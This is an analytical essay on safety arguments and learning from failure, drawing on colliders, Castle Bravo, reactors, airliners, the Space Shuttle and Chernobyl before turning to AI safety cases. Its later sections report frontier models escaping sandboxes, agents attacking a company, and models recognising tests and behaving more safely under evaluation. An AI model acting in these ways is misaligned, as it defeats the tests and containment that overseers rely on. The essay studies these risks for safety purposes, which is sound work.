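After RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument had ignored observation selection effects. They accounted for these effects and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues call the omission a demonstrated flaw. Thomas, who thinks survival counts as evidence, might disagree. Either way, the argument RHIC relied on during those years had not addressed a serious objection.

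The LHC's main safety analysis had a sturdier structure. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, offered three arguments about black holes, which Ord and colleagues summarise. Each matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different theories predict that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be a danger that cosmic rays had not already revealed. Black holes that cannot evaporate probably cannot do this either.
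3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or grow fast enough that cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are very dense, so they would stop even fast-moving black holes, and astronomers can see that many of them are old.

A safety argument for one collider doesn't necessarily apply to a more powerful one. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did the same kind of analysis for a proposed collider with a collision energy of 100 trillion electronvolts, about seven times the LHC's design energy. They could do this before anyone built the collider because cosmic rays already reach higher energies.

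### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and made much more tritium than expected. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of a model that fails even though the underlying theory is sound, because the designers understood nuclear physics but left out an important reaction.

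The laboratory that made this mistake had produced the ignition report less than eight years earlier. The yield was roughly two to four times the prediction. If Konopinski and his colleagues had underestimated the energy gained from fusion by the same factor, the error would have exceeded their margin of 1.6 at the worst temperature. Their conclusion would still have been right, because no bomb could produce that temperature over a large enough region.

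The two calculations also had different purposes. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a realistic prediction, so an error could go in either direction. The writers of the ignition report wanted an upper limit, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. A similar limit for Castle Bravo might have assumed that all the lithium would react, which would have been a much better guide to how far away people needed to be, though a poor forecast of the yield.

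### The Reactor Safety Study

The ignition problem centred on a single energy balance, whereas a nuclear power station has thousands of parts and a human crew, and can fail in many ways. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT tried to calculate the risk anyway. The team traced how an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, might lead to others, and multiplied the estimated probabilities in each sequence. They estimated that the chance of a reactor's core melting was about one in 20,000 per year of operation.

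The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but said it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted.

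By early 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.7 core melts in that time. There were three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and five melted cores, because Fukushima lost three reactors. If the estimate had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. Counting smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would widen the gap between the expected and actual numbers.

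But Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants, and their estimate was not meant to cover a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one major core melt. At the estimated rate, the expected number of melts is about 0.2 and the chance of at least one is about 18%, so the American record doesn't refute the estimate. The study also identified small leaks and operator errors as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

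Such a calculation can miss a shared cause of failure if it treats failures as independent. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at once. NASA managers' estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further from the record than Rasmussen's were for reactors.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for the problem that these cases share. When a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its total probability is

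P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where the bar means "given". In their example, the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The table shows how the result changes with other numbers.

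| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

The second row uses a real figure. Giddings and Mangano published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below one in 10⁴⁰. The formula gives almost the same result for this figure as for one in a billion, because the chance of an error is much larger than either. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate that is already high, as the last row shows, and can even lower it slightly.

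To judge how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. This is only a rough guide, since many flawed papers are never retracted, while a collider's safety report receives much more attention than an ordinary paper.

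A forecaster can also check the theory, the model and the arithmetic separately. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but a poor model. The arithmetic was wrong for the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

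The risk given a flawed argument is harder to estimate. A flawed safety argument is no evidence either way, so we should go back to roughly the risk we would have assumed without it. For colliders that risk seems low, because each disaster requires several unproven ideas about physics to all be true. Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume this. They calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified such a low number.

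One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper might be wrong. But even with a 90% chance that readers should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value, the weighted average of the two answers would be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

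A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if the chance that both share the same flaw is one in 10,000, the total risk is about one in ten million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are valuable because they use fairly different evidence, though all three depend on some of the same physics.

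### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI systems.

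In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from deployment to training. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as AI systems become more capable. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

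The calculations about ignition and colliders relied on well-tested laws. Physicists could extrapolate from the laboratory to a fireball because energy is conserved in both. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Unlike a nitrogen nucleus, an AI system might also behave well only when it recognises a test, as Kokotajlo warned. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until leaving in 2026, shares that fear, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

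OpenAI's leaders have proposed a scale for measuring progress towards dangerous systems. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published.

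Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to calculate a safety margin. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate a safety factor for each temperature because they had a theory of how temperature affected the gain and loss of energy. Without a theory connecting perplexity to the loss of human control, AI developers could know that they had reached a threshold but not how much margin was left.

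Developers can still try to set a limit on the possible harm by assuming the worst about a system's motives. OpenAI partly does this during training. It says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, so it keeps models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of them.

This resembles the ignition report's policy of exaggerating the danger, but the limit is much weaker. Physicists knew roughly how much energy a bomb could release, but nobody knows all the ways out of a sandbox, so a better model may escape even if today's best one fails. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided that sandboxes were not enough, and it now also monitors its frontier models in most settings. Superintelligence also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nobody can look at the results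 of natural experiments with more capable systems.

A safety case can also fail because nobody thought of the process that mattered, as happened with the Castle Bravo prediction. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries that they rely on listing risks, much as Byrnes worried about lists of prohibitions. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

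OpenAI has made more progress on review. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team must look for flaws in each safety case, independently estimate the risk, and write a dissent. The team has to answer it, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the training run. Ord and colleagues had recommended something similar for colliders, with one team of experts assessing the risk and another arguing that it was serious. But everyone in OpenAI's process works for the company, and they may share its assumptions and its interest in going ahead.

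In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
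4. Researchers could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims support one another less than Giddings and Mangano's arguments do. If the fourth is false, models might have reasoned their way to subversion without anyone noticing, and the evidence for the second and third would be much weaker. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi thinks this arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. It still provides more outside review than the ignition report received, because that report remained classified until 1979.

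Suppose a company's safety case put the risk of an irrecoverable failure at one in a million, and reviewers thought there was a 10% chance that the case was flawed. The total risk would depend almost entirely on how likely such a failure was if the case was flawed. Someone who put that probability at 0.1% would get a total of about 0.01%, and someone who put it at 90% would get about 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a low figure and Yudkowsky a high one, so they could agree on how likely the safety case was to be flawed and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

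*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such rough judgements, arguing that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert probabilities, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good reason for a company to consider the risk even when nobody can calculate it. But if reviewers can't agree within a factor of 900 on the risk behind a flawed safety case, the company would gain more by finding and fixing the flaws than by reducing the one-in-a-million figure.

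## When engineers and organisations have learned from failure

In most fields, when a safety argument is wrong, something eventually breaks, and engineers can find out why and change the design. Jet airliners became extremely safe largely in this way, although accidents killed more than 30,000 people on board in the process. But people don't always learn from the failures they survive. NASA and the Soviet nuclear industry both had clear warnings before their worst accidents, and neither acted on them in time.

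### Jet airliners

In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Ten years later they had fewer than five. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.18 per million. The rate has fallen roughly two hundredfold since 1959, although the comparison is not exact because IATA also counts propeller-driven airliners.

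Crash investigators look for causes that other aircraft might share. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in regular service, broke up in the air within three months. British investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of many flights. The cabin split, which pointed to metal fatigue as the cause. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and other manufacturers could also use the finding.

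Such improvements can accumulate when each new aircraft resembles the last. The table compares four generations of the Boeing 737, using figures from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

| Generation | Aircraft lost | Losses per million departures | Fatal losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
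| 737-600, -700, -800 and -900 | 23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The first three generations of the Boeing 737 became steadily safer, though pilot training, air traffic control and airports also improved. The MAX has a higher rate of fatal losses than its predecessor, but that rate is based on only two crashes. If the MAX were as safe as the previous generation, there would still be about a 12% chance of two or more fatal losses in the roughly 7.4 million departures it has made.

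The investigations gave much stronger evidence of a problem than the rates do. They found that in both crashes, software reacting to one faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Even in this industry, people can learn too slowly to prevent the next accident. The second crash came less than five months after the first, while Boeing was still working on a software change and regulators were letting the aircraft fly.

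John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, estimates that critical systems in modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he argues that tests and calculations alone could not have made airliners this reliable. To build a system that fails at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything likely to go wrong in that time. To reach 100,000 hours, they also have to understand rarer events, and each further step makes it more likely that they have overlooked something that matters.

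No manufacturer could confirm such a low rate by testing, as Butler and Finelli's calculations for a similar target showed. But the world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing. If they all shared a fault that caused one failure per billion hours, there would be a failure about once every 13 years. Ordinary passenger flights therefore expose faults that no test programme would find, and engineers learn about these faults by investigating the failures.

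This works only if aircraft are similar enough for a lesson from one to apply to others. Downer therefore gives much of the credit to manufacturers' caution about new designs. Manufacturers delayed or gave up promising materials and technologies, paid for research into failures and close calls, and accepted findings that they were at fault. Regulators can't fully enforce these habits. For example, they can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but someone still has to judge whether a design counts as new.

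Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives new technology more of the credit, citing each new generation of aircraft as well as continuous small improvements. Airbus has a commercial interest in crediting new aircraft, but its account is compatible with Downer's if manufacturers introduce new technology slowly enough to learn from it.

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that these practices transfer to other technologies much less well than people are led to believe. One reason is limited experience. The world has about 30,000 commercial jets but only a few hundred power reactors, so reactor engineers have far fewer failures to study.

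### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of about a thousand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, reported the estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

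NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before *Challenger*'s last flight and had brought every crew home. This record could not settle the disagreement about risk. The chance of 24 successes in a row is about 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the managers' lower estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.

The history of similar rockets was more informative. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success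 was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Engineers also had direct evidence of danger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

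Officials also relied on a formula for predicting erosion, made by fitting a curve to data. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising, even without the other uncertainties.

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched on 28 January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying because of the cold weather. Managers overruled them. A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke up about a minute after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

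NASA apparently learned from failures of the shuttle's main engines, but it also relaxed its rules for approving them. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had roughly 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had studied each failure and apparently fixed many of the causes. Under the original rule, NASA approved an engine for a given running time only if two others had run for twice as long without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the shortest running time after which inspectors had so far found a crack. It justified the change by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure.

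NASA redesigned the booster joint after *Challenger*, and the joint caused no further losses. But in 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing during launch, causing the shuttle to break up on its way back to Earth and killing another seven people. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem.

Investigators of the *Columbia* accident reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failings that led to the *Challenger* accident. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* quotes their report: "NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out." NASA had learned to distrust a particular joint, but it had not learned to question the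 reasoning that had made the joint seem safe.

NASA lost a shuttle on 2 of the program's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

In a 2011 retrospective study, NASA analysts estimated the risk of the early space shuttle flights at roughly 1 in 10 and that of the last ones at about 1 in 90. If each of the first 24 flights had carried a 1 in 10 risk, the chance that all would succeed would have been about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the 1 in 10 estimate is too high.

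### Chernobyl

Soviet engineers knew about a dangerous fault in the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, more than two years before the accident of 26 April 1986. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an international group of nuclear safety advisers, describes the fault and explains why nobody corrected it.

The fault was in the rods that operators used to control the reactor and shut it down:

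1. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, which slowed the chain reaction, with a length of graphite hanging below it.
2. When operators raised a rod fully, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite.
3. When the rod started to come down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor.
4. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction there briefly sped up before the absorbing section arrived.

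The emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power when most of the rods were fully raised. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in completely.

Three earlier events should have led to corrections.

| Year | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident at Leningrad Unit 1 showed that a local rise in the chain reaction could damage an RBMK | Limited changes. Chernobyl's operators were unaware of its nature and causes |
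| 1982 | Fuel failed at Chernobyl Unit 1, which revealed more weaknesses | At most limited changes |
| 1983 | Engineers discovered the rod effect while starting up new reactors at Ignalina and at Chernobyl Unit 4 | The chief designer told other plants and promised changes but did not make them |

The third discovery took place partly in the reactor that later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Engineers proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting the number of rods that operators could fully raise at once. According to the IAEA report, people apparently assumed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

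A safety rule required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, a quantity known as the operating reactivity margin. Later research found that with a margin of seven, the emergency rods would speed up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds. But the instruments that measured the margin were about 50 metres from the control desk, the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the automatic protection system didn't take the margin into account. This supports a LessWrong commenter's claim that the control room didn't display the value operators needed.

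The operators also misunderstood the rule. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test that led to the accident, said in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators thought the minimum existed to help them spread power evenly through the reactor. Regulators had added it after the Leningrad accident, so Chernobyl's staff had received the instruction without the full reason for it. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the operators, but the IAEA report supports his account on this point.

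The report still gives the operators some of the blame. They were supposed to begin the test at 700 megawatts but couldn't reach that level, so they changed the plan on the spot and began at 200. The advisers also accept that nobody may ever know whether the rods were the final trigger.

No international report explained the rod fault until several years after the accident. The advisers' first report, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who had mostly blamed the operators and had not disclosed the fault. Soviet engineers later added a system that inserted emergency rods in 2.5 seconds, a numerical display of the margin in the control room, and fixed absorbers to make the reactor more stable. A Soviet commission concluded that designers had known about all the deficiencies in the shutdown system before the accident, and that clear proposals to remove them had existed.

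Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Investigators study the warnings that came before a disaster, but no one makes a comparable study of all the warnings that proved harmless. We therefore need a larger sample than Chernobyl and the shuttle to tell how often organisations ignore a warning that matters.

### Whether organisations learn more from failure

In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, and asked whether each organisation's earlier successes and failures predicted the result of its next launch. They concluded that organisations learn more effectively from failure than from success, and forget what they learned from failure more slowly.

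Their method has a serious weakness. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the same basic method on random data, where no learning was possible. Each dataset contained 1,000 simulated events, each with a 1% chance of failure. The method found statistically significant learning from failure far more often than the expected 5% of the time.

The reason is clear when the events are grouped by how many failures came before them. The first group ends with the first failure, the second with the second failure, and so on, so every group except the last consists of successes followed by a single failure. Within a group, the failure always comes when the count of past successes is highest, so accumulating successes appears to make failure more likely. To offset this effect, the method makes accumulating failures appear protective, and it would do so even for coin tosses, where past results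 don't affect later ones.

The paper recommends instead looking at how each outcome affects the next few attempts. Applying this method to liver transplants produced no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure was more likely after an earlier failure.

They did not reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai could still be right. Madsen and Desai also included other variables, which may weaken the distortion. But for now, their result is not good evidence that failure teaches more than success. New rockets failed on 45% of first flights but only 6% of third flights. This is some evidence that builders improve with experience, but the rates don't show how much they learned from failures rather than successes.

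Organisations may also learn less than they could because people hide failures they expect to be blamed for. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy.

### Near misses

As accidents become rarer, organisations have to learn more from near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to study near misses and small failures before a major one occurs. Organisations often find this difficult because a near miss also looks like a success.

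In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Although the near miss depended on luck, participants rated the manager about as highly after it as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure.

In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about past failures and told only one of them about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often. Coming through safely is some evidence that a risk is low, so feeling slightly safer isn't always a mistake. But the participants already had data on the risk, and NASA made much the same error with its O-rings even though the cause of the erosion was poorly understood.

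How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

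Airlines appear to have the same difficulty. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined airline safety records, covering 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 according to The Enterprise. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Airlines most need to study the less obvious near misses, since nothing else will draw their attention to them.

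*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, explains how people can learn from an event that has happened once or never. They can examine a single event in detail and from several points of view, and ask what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. The paper also explains why people draw opposite conclusions from the same event. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one person sees how close the aircraft came to disaster and another sees that the pilot prevented it. Both are right, and the event alone doesn't show which point matters more for the next flight.

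In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes many such events in the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring then made the wrong alarm sound at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan argues that secrecy and the fear of blame kept the armed forces from learning as much as they could have from such events, and that officials often took the events as proof that the safeguards worked.

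People learn more from near misses by investigating them than by merely counting them. Suppose a company carries out a dangerous operation 100 times and has 20 near misses but no disaster, and suppose every disaster would begin in the same way as these near misses. The estimated chance of a near miss is about 20%. By the formula for a clean record, the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster could be as high as 14%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 2.8% on the chance of disaster per operation, barely below the 3% we would get by ignoring the near misses. But if investigators found that a broken latch had caused 15 of the 20 near misses, the company could fix the latch.

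A near miss can also show that a safety argument is wrong. The shuttle's designers had not expected the O-rings to erode, so the first eroded ring was evidence that they had misunderstood the joint it sealed. From then on, NASA had no good reason to trust a risk estimate that assumed the joint worked as designed.

### Five conditions for learning

Wildavsky defended trial and error because people learn from their mistakes. The cases above suggest that they do so reliably only when five conditions hold:

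1. Someone survives the failure and can still act.
2. People who can interpret the failure find out about it.
3. They trace it to a cause.
4. The next design is similar enough for the lesson to apply.
5. Someone with the authority to change the design or its use does so.

The table applies them to three of these cases and to a failure that killed everyone.

| Condition | Comet crashes, 1954 | O-ring erosion before *Challenger* | RBMK rod tests, 1983 | A failure that kills everyone |
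|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can still act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right people know | Yes | Yes | Designers did, but operators did not understand the danger | No |
| They find the cause | Yes | Only in part | Yes | No |
| The lesson applies to the next design | Yes | Yes | Yes | There is no next design |
| Someone with authority acts | Yes | Not in time | Not in time | No |

An irrecoverable failure doesn't always remove all five conditions. NASA could not recover Mars Observer, but it could investigate the loss and change its later probes. Its engineers mainly had trouble with the third condition, because the transmitter was off and they had to infer the cause by elimination. If a failure kills everyone, the first condition is not met, so the other four can't be met either.

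Near misses meet the first condition by definition. They can also make the third easier to meet, because the equipment is often intact. NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters from the sea, so engineers could measure how far each O-ring had eroded. But a near miss stops before the disaster, so it provides little direct evidence about the last steps towards it. The alarm in Wisconsin exposed a wiring fault, but it could not show whether a mistaken take-off would have led to nuclear war.

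Near misses are least likely to meet the fifth condition. Regulators can ground a fleet after a fatal crash, and relatives and newspapers demand an explanation, but after a near miss a manager may have to stop profitable work because of an accident that hasn't happened. An organisation can decide in advance which events will stop work and who has the power to stop it. NASA might have grounded the shuttle at the first sign of O-ring erosion if its rules had required it to do so regardless of what managers thought of the risk.

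The fourth condition is the hardest to judge for AI. People were able to investigate and respond after the AI incidents of 2026, but what they learned will help with a superintelligence only if that system resembles the ones that failed.

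## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

Yudkowsky expects lessons from weak AI systems to carry over to stronger ones too poorly to prevent disaster, whereas Christiano and Marks expect them to carry over well enough to lower the risk substantially. Some fixes found on small models have worked on somewhat larger ones. But tests gave little warning of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, and models have become better at recognising when people are testing them.

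### How a safe test differs from the decisive situation

In his comment under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Kokotajlo lists ways the decisive situation could differ from every earlier test. The system will probably be new, and developers rarely change one thing at a time. As he describes it, they try many possible improvements, combine them, test the combination at small scale, then build a large version and use it inside the company to see what it can do. With rockets, fairly minor design changes have led to major problems that nobody foresaw.

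A capable system may also change while it works. Kokotajlo imagines a huge number of copies of one system running a research programme, making discoveries every hour and debating strategy. Even if they sincerely followed their developer's rules in every test, they might later meet an argument that changes their minds. He compares this to testing a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

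Weaker and stronger AI systems also differ in power, as Yudkowsky's comparison with lending money suggested. In another of his examples, philosophers in a Greek city try to choose a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that people are watching and can punish him, and his mind will change as he grows up.

Finally, the system may be able to tell a test from real use. Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Tests of this capsule would be nearly worthless, because much of the program depends on that variable and nobody can understand the code.

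*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode while the tests ran. People programmed the cars to do this, but an AI system might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. An inspector could detect the switch by measuring a car's exhaust on an ordinary road, since one dirty car does little harm. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it real power and see whether it abused that power, which nobody could do safely.

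### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that people are testing it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously mentioned being tested in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The figure had reached 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn's employer, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied those models with OpenAI. The lower figure appears to come from a different company's model, so the two figures don't show how quickly awareness grew in any one system. Both may also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

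Researchers have also altered models' awareness of being tested. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed this awareness and less common when they added it. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be partly due to awareness of the test.

How much tests understate misbehaviour depends on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.206 × 1% + 0.794 × 10%, or about 8.1%, which is fairly close to the 10% they should expect in real use. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will measure about 1.5%.

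*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to improve a set of test scenarios, used by AI developers, in which a model has an incentive to undermine human oversight. The researchers tried to identify and remove the features that made models suspicious, and found this "quite a challenge".

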